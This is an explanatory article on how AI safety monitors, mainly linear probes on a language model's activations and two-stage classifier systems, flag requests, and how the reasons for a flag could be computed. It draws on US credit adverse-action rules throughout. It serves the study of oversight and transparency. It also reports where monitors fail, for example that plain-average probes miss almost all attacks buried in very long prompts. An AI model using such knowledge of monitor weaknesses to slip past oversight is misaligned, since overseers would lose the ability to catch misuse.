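# Explaining a safety monitor's flags: what reviewers, developers and flagged users can do with the reasons

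## What a safety monitor reports, and who acts on it

A safety monitor scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activity, and flags the cases that score above a set threshold. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, use monitors to catch requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm, because models trained to refuse such requests still answer some of them. Someone then has to act on the flag, and someone usually wants to know the reason for it. The simplest monitors compute the score as a sum, so software can list the largest terms as the reasons, but it is much less clear that the list helps the person who receives it. US lenders have had to give reasons of roughly this form for refusing credit since the 1970s. For about a decade, researchers have also worked on an alternative, the counterfactual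 explanation, which states what would have had to be different to change the result. Experience with both forms bears on what a monitor's operators can usefully tell people.

### One flagged request

A student preparing for a security certification might ask a chatbot how the attackers behind the 2017 Equifax data breach exploited a flaw in Apache Struts, a piece of web software. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same question as an example of a harmless request that resembles an attack. Anthropic likewise classes certifications and questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign in its published list of cyber uses for its model Claude Fable 5. A safety monitor might still flag the student's question.

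The language model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and, on the way to its answer, computes thousands of numbers for each token. These numbers are its activations. A linear probe is a monitor whose score is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, take this as their baseline monitor, and in slightly simplified notation it is:

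score = w·a + b = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

flag if score > threshold

Here a is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights and b is the constant. Developers fit w and b on examples labelled harmful or harmless. They usually then pass the score through a sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as an estimated probability of harm. The sigmoid always rises with the score, so it keeps cases in the same order, and a threshold on one scale has an exact equivalent on the other.

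Suppose the student's question yields just three activations, 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, with weights of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5, and the constant is −1.5. The three terms are then 2.4, −0.4 and 0.5. Adding them to the constant gives a score of 1.0, or a probability of about 0.73. If the threshold is a score of 0.5, the monitor flags the question, mostly because of the first activation.

A real probe has far more terms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much computation a probe needs, using a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all of these activations has about 188,000 weights, and none of the activations has a name. So the exact list of reasons exists, but nobody could understand it until someone had re-expressed the score in features that are meaningful to people. Such probes are attractive because they need little extra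 computation. The language model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas even a small separate language model would need around 8 billion.

A conversation also has many tokens, each with its own activations. Oldfield and colleagues average the activations over the whole prompt and score the average. Cunningham and colleagues score the answer as the model writes it, and keep a running average of the token scores so that one odd word does not set off the monitor. Both results are weighted sums of activations, so the exact split still holds after averaging.

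Choosing a threshold means deciding which mistakes to tolerate. A false positive is a flag on a harmless case, and a false negative is a harmful case that the monitor lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error, in which a wrong flag on an ordinary prompt counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a wrong flag on a harmless security question 2. The student's question belongs to the last group, where they regard an occasional wrong flag as acceptable. Anthropic went further when it launched Fable 5. It set the classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably benign, and it made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model. Part of the reason for the student's flag might therefore be that the company set the threshold very low. A list of contributions would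 not include that reason, because it shows how much of the score comes from each feature and does not explain the threshold.

Not all companies define "false positive" the same way, either. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, applies the term to uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". This excludes some harmless work, such as that of a penetration tester, whom a firm pays to attack its own systems. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block this work because they cannot verify who is asking or whether that person is authorized. Anthropic would therefore count the flag as correct, but the tester would call it a mistake, and it is one under the definition above.

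What happens to the student next depends on the company and on which monitor raised the flag. A flag from a first monitor that uses little compute often leads only to a slower check by one that uses more. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the answer stops appearing on the screen while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume. If the second check also flags the exchange, the student sees the consequences. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, describes two of them. The system blocks some requests and sends others to a less capable model, with a notice and a label on the reply. The same page says the trigger may be something the user never typed, such as a file, a search result or a stored memory.

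A flag can also affect the user's account. OpenAI tells users that extra checks on an account vary in length and that new potentially risky activity can extend them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra, the first model the company rated "Critical" for cyber capability, refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. A company can also pass the conversation to a human reviewer, who may clear it, or restrict or close the account.

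### Where linear monitors are in use

The best-documented linear monitor in production is the first stage of the system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's earlier system relied on separate language models, which it had trained on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham and colleagues put a linear probe in front. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and when its score exceeds a threshold the exchange goes to a classifier that they built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score combines the two:

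final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The exact split can therefore fully explain why an exchange went to the second stage. It can only partly explain a refusal, because the list of contributions would have to show the classifier's share as one large entry with no breakdown.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic without acting on users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second look, and the whole system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. *Exstill* (2026), a November 2026 paper on hardware for language models, still describes a linear probe of this kind as Anthropic's screen for all traffic.

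The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, but *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". If nearly all traffic is harmless, the system cannot have refused much more than 0.05% of harmless queries. However, a reviewer cannot tell from this figure how many of the 50 refusals were wrong, and where real harm is rare, most of them could be. An earlier two-stage version without a probe had refused 0.036% of production traffic, so adding the probe did not lower the refusal rate. It did reduce the computation needed roughly eightfold and improve resistance to attack. On harmless scientific requests, the probe by itself flagged more often than the separate classifiers did.

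Google DeepMind has put probes against cyber misuse into the versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues publish error rates that separate harmless from harmful cases. They compared several designs on requests from outside the training data:

| Monitor, as tested by Kramár and colleagues | Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless security requests wrongly flagged | Harmless multi-turn security conversations wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed |
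|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 1.01% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention-based probe (their choice) | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Length is what defeats the linear designs here. A plain average over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes a short harmful passage until almost nothing remains of it; taking the peak of a running average recovers the passage but also flags three in four harmless conversations about security. The design that Kramár and colleagues preferred decides from the activations themselves how much each token should count, and it first passes them through a small neural network. That makes it more accurate, and it also means that the score is no longer a fixed weighted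 sum with an exact split. In their combined system the probe settles the clear cases and leaves the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. (The student should not expect much relief from a bigger monitor: Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged a larger share of harmless security requests than the plain linear probe did.)

Less is public about other deployments. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was adding "probes" on Claude's internal activity to flag misuse in real time, along with the ability to block traffic. OpenAI added classifiers on activations with GPT-5.6, but *Path to Astra* does not state whether they are linear. OpenAI's system card for that model reports that its cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and acknowledges that they can create friction for benign users. So linear monitors are certainly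 in use, but the firm evidence is for their use as a first stage that takes little compute, followed by something less transparent.

### Who needs the reason

The reviewer, the developer and the student might each read the reason for the student's flag, and each needs something different from it. The reviewer has to decide whether this one flag is right. A reason helps with that if it points to something in the conversation that distinguishes a student from an attacker. Repeating that the conversation is about exploits doesn't help, because the reviewer already knows that.

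Developers need to know why the monitor errs, and a single case seldom shows that. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how developers then rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in detail, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology queries triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. The paper on the first generation of these classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports preliminary success with a similar process, in which developers retrained with added categories of harmless content that the previous version had tended to refuse. In both cases, it helped developers to know what kind of harmless request kept setting off the classifier.

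The flagged person wants to know whether the flag can be corrected or, if not, how to avoid another. On Claude, the student can edit the message and retry, or send feedback. Someone with legitimate defensive work can apply to a verification programme for fewer restrictions. To choose sensibly among these options, they need to know why the monitor flagged the message. Editing the message won't help if an attached file triggered the flag, and verification is the wrong remedy for a question the monitor was never supposed to catch.

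Philosophers have names for the purposes behind these needs. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three purposes that an explanation can serve when decisions are automated in areas such as hiring and lending. Justification concerns whether using the model at all is defensible for everyone it affects, which depends on whether it is reliable, fair and legitimate. Experts do most of the assessment, and the public is given assurance. Recourse is the ability to get a better result in future by changing something. It presumes a cooperative setting, in which the person accepts that the decision was sound. Contestability is the ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it reversed. Huang and Grote tie it to information that the person can use as a basis for demanding a reversal. How strong that information must be depends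 on whether it has to start a review or win one. Here the setting is adversarial, because the person suspects an error and the institution may be better off if nobody finds it.

These purposes do not match the three people one to one. The developer's work mainly serves justification. The flagged person may want recourse or contestability, which require different responses. The student contests the flag by arguing that nothing was wrong with the question, but seeks recourse by rewording it as if something had been. The reviewer fits least well, because Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that no human makes the final decision. They acknowledge that when a human does, the person contesting the result also needs to understand how that human used the model's output. Humans will often make the final decision on a safety monitor's flags, at least when an account is at stake.

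The easiest explanation to compute for a linear monitor is a feature attribution, which lists the features and how much each contributed to the score. It is exact for the linear part of the score. Does this list serve justification, recourse or contestability, and does it give the reviewer, the developer or the student anything to act on?

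## How lenders choose the reasons for a refusal

A US lender that refuses an application, closes an account or worsens its terms has to send the customer an adverse action notice. The notice lists the few factors that counted most against them, which the law calls the principal reasons. Each reason can be as short as "length of residence", and many come from scores that add up points for each factor, much as a linear monitor adds up its terms. Lenders therefore faced the same problem decades ago that arises in explaining a monitor's flags. They had to choose which of a score's many factors to list, because the notice has room for only about four.

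### Why Congress required reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later Congress rewrote it in *Public Law 94-239* (1976), extending the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The new version also gave applicants the right to a statement of reasons when a lender takes adverse action against them. A lender must announce its decision within thirty days of receiving a completed application, and must either include the reasons or explain how to get them. Small lenders may give the reasons orally, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 6516* (1976), a memorandum that summarised the bill for President Ford.

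The Senate committee's report gave several reasons for the requirement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the Act's regulations from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011, quotes them in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). One was deterrence, and the committee called the notices a "strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a refused applicant complained that a finance company had given no specific reasons and had not disclosed its use of a credit report. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. This deterrent works before the lender sends any notice, and it doesn't depend on whether applicants understand the notice.

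The committee also wanted to inform applicants, so that they could try to improve their standing, and to expose mistakes, since a lender might have acted on wrong or incomplete information. (It hoped for more competition among lenders, too.)

These aims match fairly well the three purposes Huang and Grote distinguish. Deterrence contributes to justification, informing applicants helps with recourse, and exposing mistakes helps with contestability. Congress intended a single list to serve all three aims, although they call for different information. A bare list of factors may be enough to make a lender reconsider using one of them. An applicant looking for a mistake also needs to know where the data came from. An applicant who wants to do better next time needs to know in which direction to move and how far, but the law doesn't require lenders to disclose either.

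### Which factors a lender has to name

The Act requires specific reasons but doesn't specify how a lender should find them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The practical rules are in the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, under paragraph 9(b)(2).

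Under the commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered. If it used a scoring system, they must be factors that the system scored. A lender that counted the age of the applicant's car has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender may not substitute a reason that sounds more sensible, or tick the nearest entry on the regulation's sample form if that entry isn't the factor it used.

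The lender also may not leave out any principal reason for the refusal. This matters as much as accuracy, because a list of true reasons can still mislead by omission. Without this rule, a lender that refused someone over a recent bankruptcy and a high card balance could mention only the balance.

Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons. The CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders have largely treated four as the maximum. Four is plenty for a short scorecard, but when hundreds of inputs each move the score slightly, stopping at four can conflict with the duty to omit nothing important, and the lender has to decide which reasons count as "principal".

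Under another rule, lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. They can list "length of residence" as a reason, even though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative. This omission matters little when the direction is obvious, but it matters more when either a high or a low value can count against an applicant, as happens with some newer models.

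Under the commentary, if a single factor automatically leads to refusal, such as having declared bankruptcy or being a minor, the lender must name that factor. If an application is incomplete but the lender decides on it anyway, the lender can't cite the missing information as the reason for a refusal.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the notice to disclose that the lender used outside information, such as a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries on the report is one of them. These factors explain the score, which may have come from an outside company, while the principal reasons explain the lender's decision on the application. The two lists can differ, and a lender that discloses the key factors must still give the principal reasons.

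Many lenders combine a score with human judgement, and the commentary's rule for choosing reasons then depends on where the application failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed the score but an employee refused the application after reading the file, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. Some applications score in a middle range that leads to neither approval nor refusal, so an employee decides. A refusal then needs reasons from both the score and the employee's assessment, and four in total is still the sensible limit.

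The grey band is the closest match to a safety monitor that passes a conversation to a human reviewer. If the reviewer closes the account, the monitor's largest contributions explain why the conversation reached the reviewer, but not how the reviewer judged it. A lender in the same position would have to report both. By the same rule, the operator of a two-stage system such as Anthropic's could not report only the linear probe's reasons.

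### One applicant and two lists of reasons

To follow any of these rules, a lender must know which factors were the principal ones, but it can't read them directly from a scorecard. Suppose a scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 150. An applicant receives 60 points for payment history, 25 for card use (the share of their available credit they have drawn), 20 for the age of their accounts and 15 for inquiries (how often they have recently applied for credit). The total is 120, so the lender refuses.

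To call any factor a reason for the refusal, the lender has to compare the applicant with someone else, because all four factors added points to the score. Inquiries added the least, 15 points, but that is as much as most people get on this scorecard. Payment history added the most, 60 points, yet it could still be the weakest part of the application if other people usually get 95.

After three rounds of public comment, the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote Regulation B, issued a 1982 interpretation that settled how lenders should choose reasons from point-based scores. The current commentary allows the lender to compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender takes the group's average points for each factor and picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

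| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 95 | 35 |
| Card use | 25 | 45 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Account age | 20 | 22 | 2 | 50 | 30 |
| Inquiries | 15 | 13 | −2 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 150 | 30 | 210 | 90 |

Suppose the lender gives two reasons. If it compares this applicant with people who barely passed, the principal reasons are card use and payment history. If it compares this applicant with all applicants, they are payment history and account age. The commentary permits either list.

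Both lists are based on correct arithmetic, but they account for different gaps. In each column, the shortfalls add up exactly to the difference between the totals. The comparison near the pass mark divides up the 30 points the applicant lacked, while the comparison with everyone divides up 90 points, three times as many.

That seems to favour the comparison with applicants who barely passed, at least for someone who asks why they were refused when others were accepted. Those who barely passed had accounts about as young as this applicant's, averaging 22 points for account age against the applicant's 20. An applicant who reads "account age" on the notice would probably assume that successful applicants scored much higher on it, but those who barely passed did not.

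The other list can be more useful for finding a mistake behind the refusal, though, even if it explains the refusal less well. Suppose the credit bureau's file is missing the applicant's oldest account, and the correct figure for account age is 50 points. The correct total is then 150, and the lender should have approved the loan. The comparison with all applicants puts account age on the notice, where the applicant may see that something is wrong. The comparison with applicants near the pass mark leaves it off, because they also tend to score low on account age.

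Some lenders use neither average. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes lenders that look for the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the maximum possible score. FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new technology in finance, drew up the framework from discussions with large banks. If the maxima on the invented card were 110, 60, 80 and 20, the shortfalls would be 50, 35, 60 and 5, and account age would move to the top. FinRegLab notes a practical advantage of this method. When lenders raise or lower their pass marks as the economy changes, they have to recalculate the averages near the pass mark, but the maxima stay the same. The drawback is that the method compares applicants with a perfect applicant, who may not exist.

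The commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either approved comparison. This requirement is loose, because the approved comparisons can differ on one of two reasons. It also weakens the rule against omissions. A lender that would rather not mention account age can compare applicants with those near the pass mark, so that account age is no longer a principal reason. Nothing in the commentary suggests that lenders do this on purpose, but the rule can't prevent it, because whether a factor is "principal" depends on which comparison the lender chose.

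A safety monitor's exact score does not determine a single list of reasons. Two operators could run the same linear probe on the same message, split the score into contributions without error, and still give the user different explanations because they compared the message with different reference cases.

### Models that do more than add up points

A scorecard scores each factor separately, but lenders increasingly use machine-learning models, in which the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Suppose a model adds 30 points of risk only when an applicant has both high card use and a recent missed payment. The lender can't look up a weight that shows how many of those points belong to card use.

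Some lenders tried to get round this by fitting a second, linear model to imitate the first and explaining that instead. FinRegLab reports wide agreement that this fails, because the imitation doesn't accurately measure how much each variable matters in the real model, and it advises against using such methods for notices. A monitor's developers might be tempted to do the same when their monitor isn't linear. Other lenders constrain the model from the start so that people can read it directly. The rest mostly use Shapley values, which divide a result among the factors that jointly produced it.

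The idea is to start from the reference case and switch the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score moves at each step. Because the order can matter, the method averages over every possible order:

contribution of factor i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of factors switched to the applicant's values before factor i, and v(S) is the model's average score across the reference group after those switches. Suppose the reference group in the example has low card use and no missed payments. If card use switches first, the score doesn't change, and the missed payment then adds all 30 points. If the missed payment switches first, card use adds the 30 points. Averaged over the two orders, each factor adds 15 points.

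The contributions always add up to the applicant's score minus the average score of the reference group. On a simple scorecard, switching a factor changes the score by the same amount in any order, so its Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the group's average. These values are the shortfalls in the table above with the sign reversed. The Shapley method therefore extends the commentary's approach to models that aren't sums, and it needs a reference group for the same reason.

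With more than a handful of factors, there are too many orders to try one by one, so lenders choose a version of the method that suits the model. For XGBoost, which builds a model from many decision trees, FinRegLab reports that practitioners frequently use a variant designed for trees. For neural networks, they tend to use Integrated Gradients, which estimates a related quantity suited to smooth functions. Some have begun to use Owen values, which treat related variables as a group.

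Lenders use different reference groups. Much of the standard software compares each applicant with a random sample from the data used to build the model. Many lenders override this and use approved applicants, reasoning that a notice is supposed to explain a refusal. Others use everyone who applied. Strictly, the full set of approved applicants is neither of the groups the commentary describes, since it includes people who passed easily as well as those near the passing mark. A lender that uses it presumably relies on the allowance for substantially similar results, and the scorecard shows how much the reference group can matter.

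Machine-learning models also raise the question of what to count as one factor. They often contain many variables that measure nearly the same thing. FinRegLab works through an applicant with missed payments on bank cards and on retail cards, each counted over both the last 30 and the last 90 days. Those four variables have the four largest contributions. Without grouping, the notice would in effect give the same reason four times and never mention the applicant's heavy borrowing or recent bankruptcy. Lenders usually avoid this by adding up the contributions of related variables, which is legitimate because Shapley values keep their meaning when summed. The last row below shows a further grouping that a lender might choose instead:

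| Grouping | The four largest reasons, with their contributions |
|---|---|
| None | Missed bank-card payments, 30 days (0.20); missed retail-card payments, 30 days (0.20); missed bank-card payments, 90 days (0.15); missed retail-card payments, 90 days (0.15) |
| All missed card payments together | Missed card payments (0.70); share of credit in use (0.20); unsecured balances (0.10); recent bankruptcy (0.10) |
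| Bank cards and retail cards apart | Missed bank-card payments (0.35); missed retail-card payments (0.35); share of credit in use (0.20); either unsecured balances or recent bankruptcy (0.10 each) |

All three rows describe the same applicant and use the same contributions. Listing the two kinds of card separately is more specific, but it takes up an extra place on the list, so the applicant may not learn that the bankruptcy counted. Merging too much is also unhelpful, because a reason as broad as "poor credit history" gives an applicant with a long record little idea of what to check.

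FinRegLab offers guidance on grouping variables into reasons, but no formula. It suggests starting from how the developers built the variables, so that several statistics derived from the same card balance can share a reason. A correlation between two variables is a reason to discuss grouping them but doesn't justify doing so. With very rare exceptions, each variable should count towards only one reason. Data from different sources may be better kept apart. An applicant refused over a ratio of debt to income can't easily check it without knowing whether the doubtful figure is the debt, which comes from a credit bureau, or the income, which may come from tax records. Some lenders start instead from what they think customers will find useful. These are judgements about communication that can't be settled mathematically.

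The commentary's permission to leave out how a factor counted also becomes more of a problem. A model may learn that very low and very high card use are both riskier than moderate use. "Credit usage too high" would then be false for someone who lost points for using too little, while "credit usage" alone would be accurate but wouldn't tell them whether they had used too much or too little. Some lenders constrain the model so that an increase in a factor always helps or always hurts the applicant, which lets the notice state a direction. FinRegLab warns that this can make predictions worse when the U-shaped pattern is real. Other lenders write separate reasons for too few credit lines and too many, and must then make sure that each applicant gets the right one.

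Lenders can test the stated reasons before relying on them, for instance by replacing the values behind a reason with those of a stronger applicant and checking that the score improves. Some also track how often each reason appears across all refusals. A sudden shift may mean that different people are applying or that the model is behaving differently, which lenders couldn't tell from a single notice.

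The framework is a good guide to what large banks consider sound practice, but weaker evidence of how lenders behave in general, because it draws on work with banks that build their own models and doesn't count how many lenders follow each method. According to the framework, useful wording is also optional. Federal guidance doesn't mention whether an applicant can act on a reason, and a lender must name a past bankruptcy even though the applicant can't undo it.

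### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In *Circular 2022-03*, the CFPB applied the reasons rule to complex algorithms. It concluded that lenders may not use a model so opaque that they can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a footnote, it added that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

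The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation of the law but did not change the law. The circular was based on Regulation B and its commentary, which still require lenders to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors they used, with no exception for complicated models. A court could well reach the circular's conclusion from those texts alone. FinRegLab's framework, published almost a year after the withdrawal, still treats accuracy and specificity as obligations for machine-learning models. But lenders no longer have a plain official statement that complexity is no excuse, and applicants can no longer cite one.

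The CFPB made the larger change in April 2026, in its final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The rule ended the regulation's recognition of disparate-impact claims, in which a plaintiff challenges a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended this "effects test" to apply to credit. The CFPB now argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes, and that the Federal Reserve Board relied on committee reports instead of the text. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Act bans discrimination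 "on the basis of" protected traits, the same words that the Court read as covering effects in employment law.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The NCLC confirms that it did not change the section on adverse action notices, so applicants get the same reasons as before. FinRegLab describes the notices as a way for applicants, public interest groups and regulators to see where possible discrimination deserves investigation, but the reasons are now less useful for that purpose. Suppose a lender often cites length of residence in its notices, and people in one ethnic group move house more often. Under the old rule, that pattern could have started a claim, and the lender would have had to defend its use of the factor. Under the new rule, a challenger has to show that the lender chose or applied the factor intending to disadvantage the group, which is hard to show from a list of what the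 lender measured.

The deterrent the Senate committee had in mind may weaken as well, since a lender risks less by naming a neutral factor with lopsided effects. How much it weakens will depend partly on other laws. Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other loans tied to homes, and the NCLC points to state statutes that may cover credit cards, car loans and personal loans. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's own law still covers unequal effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to have the federal rule set aside. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second challenge in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from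 the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund.

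## Computing the reasons for a flag from a linear monitor

The calculation behind a list of reasons is the one lenders use on a scorecard, with activations in place of credit factors. An engineer chooses a reference case, subtracts its activations from those of the flagged case, and multiplies each difference by the probe's weight:

contribution of activation j = wⱼ(aⱼ − rⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the activation in the flagged case and rⱼ is the same activation in the reference case. The probe's constant is part of both scores, so it cancels, and the contributions add up exactly to the flagged score minus the reference score. The engineer still has to decide which reference case to use, how to name the activations, how to combine many tokens into one score, which reasons to merge and how to rank them. Each of these decisions can change which reason ranks first.

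### Choosing the reference case

The easiest reference is zero. Each contribution is then the weight times the activation, which is how Oldfield and colleagues attribute a linear probe's score to individual activations. This needs no data about other conversations, so two engineers will always get the same answer. But no real text produces activations that are all zero, and the result explains why the score is higher than the probe's constant term, which isn't what people want to know about a flag.

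The engineer can instead use the average of all the traffic that the monitor allows. Most of a chatbot's traffic has nothing to do with security, so for a flagged security question the largest contributions will tend to come from its subject. Averaging only the allowed conversations on the same subject avoids this, and the contributions then show why the monitor flagged this security question when it allows most others. But someone has to define the subject and collect the allowed conversations, which will include a few harmful ones that the monitor missed.

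The best comparison for a flagged case would be a twin that is identical except for what makes the flagged case harmful. Jiao and Anderson (2026) had such twins in *Agent Safety from Within* for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Their monitor scores a trajectory, the full record of requests, tool calls and results. They pass the trajectory through an unmodified language model, Qwen3-4B, and take 2,560 activations from one middle layer, using either the last token or the average over all tokens, whichever did better in validation. They rescale each activation to a common spread and fit a linear probe on labelled trajectories from six collections.

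They then split the probe's score on two sets of matched pairs held out of training. In 30 pairs, the messages and the agent's final action are the same, and only the description of the tool that the agent calls differs. In one of these pairs, the safe version calls the two inputs of a Twitter login tool "username" and "password". The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" with no explanation, so the tool's description doesn't show which input is the password. In the other 258 pairs, the scenario and the available tools are the same, but one agent produces harmful content and the other doesn't.

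The safe twin is the reference case, and the 2,560 contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two scores. Jiao and Anderson averaged the contributions over the pairs and found that accounting for half the difference took at least 23 activations for unsafe tool use and 16 for harmful content. The 23 tool-use activations accounted for only 11% of the difference in the harmful-content pairs, and the 16 harmful-content activations for only 1% in the tool-use pairs. They conclude that the probe's single score relies on largely separate activations for the two kinds of harm, and that training data covering one kind shouldn't count as covering the other.

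That is useful to a developer, and it shows that the exact split works on a monitor with respectable accuracy. On test cases from the same six collections, the probe reached a macro-F1 of 80.7, against 62.3 for the best open safety model tested. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful cases caught, and macro-F1 averages it over the safe and unsafe classes. When each collection was left out of training in turn, the probe's lead shrank to 1.5 points (62.6 against 61.1).

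The list of 23 activations is less useful to a reviewer. It comes from an average over 30 pairs, and a single trajectory's score may be spread across more activations. Negative contributions can also cancel positive ones, so activations that add up to half of the net difference may account for much less than half of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. Even a perfect list would contain only 23 unlabelled activations. A real flagged conversation also usually has no matching safe version to compare it with. The pairs exist because the researchers who built the tool-use collection made each unsafe trajectory by altering a safe one.

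### Putting names to the activations

Engineers usually get names from a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses a model's activations in terms of concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the autoencoder's two layers. The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, one for each concept, most of them zero. The decoder stores a fixed direction for each concept, a list as long as the original activations. It multiplies each direction by the concept's number and adds the results to approximate the original activations. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and heavy use of concepts, so the network learns to describe each token with only a few of them.

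According to *DECODE* (2026), typically less than 1% of the concepts are active on a given input. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an autoencoder on GPT-4o at OpenAI. It has about 512,000 concepts, of which about 64 are active per token. The concepts don't come with names, so a person or, more often, another language model reads the texts in which a concept is most active and writes a short description. That description may be wrong and needs to be tested separately.

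An existing probe doesn't need retraining to use these concepts. If fᵢ is how active concept i is and dᵢ is its direction, the autoencoder describes the activations as:

a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + d₀ + e

Here d₀ is a constant and e is the error, the part of the activations that the concepts fail to rebuild. Multiplying by the probe's weights gives:

score = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e + constant

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each concept i therefore has a weight, w·dᵢ, which measures how closely its direction lines up with the probe's. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to find the concepts behind a probe, but writes it as an approximation because it leaves out the error. Keeping w·e as a separate line makes the split exact. This line is the unnamed remainder, the part of the score that comes from something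 in the activations for which the autoencoder has no concept.

Suppose a probe's score, rewritten like this, has concept weights of 2.0 for exploit code, 1.5 for direct instructions and 0.5 for security vocabulary, and a constant of −2.5. A flagged conversation has activations of 0.9, 1.0 and 2.0 for these concepts and an unnamed remainder of 0.4. Its score is 1.8 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.4 − 2.5 = 2.2, above the threshold of 1.5. A typical allowed conversation about security has activations of 0.8, 0.3 and 1.9 and a remainder of 0.1, so it scores 0.6.

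| Line | Weight | Flagged case | Contribution compared with zero | Typical allowed case | Contribution compared with typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit code | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Direct instructions | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| Security vocabulary | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| Unnamed remainder | none | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 4.70 | | 1.60 |

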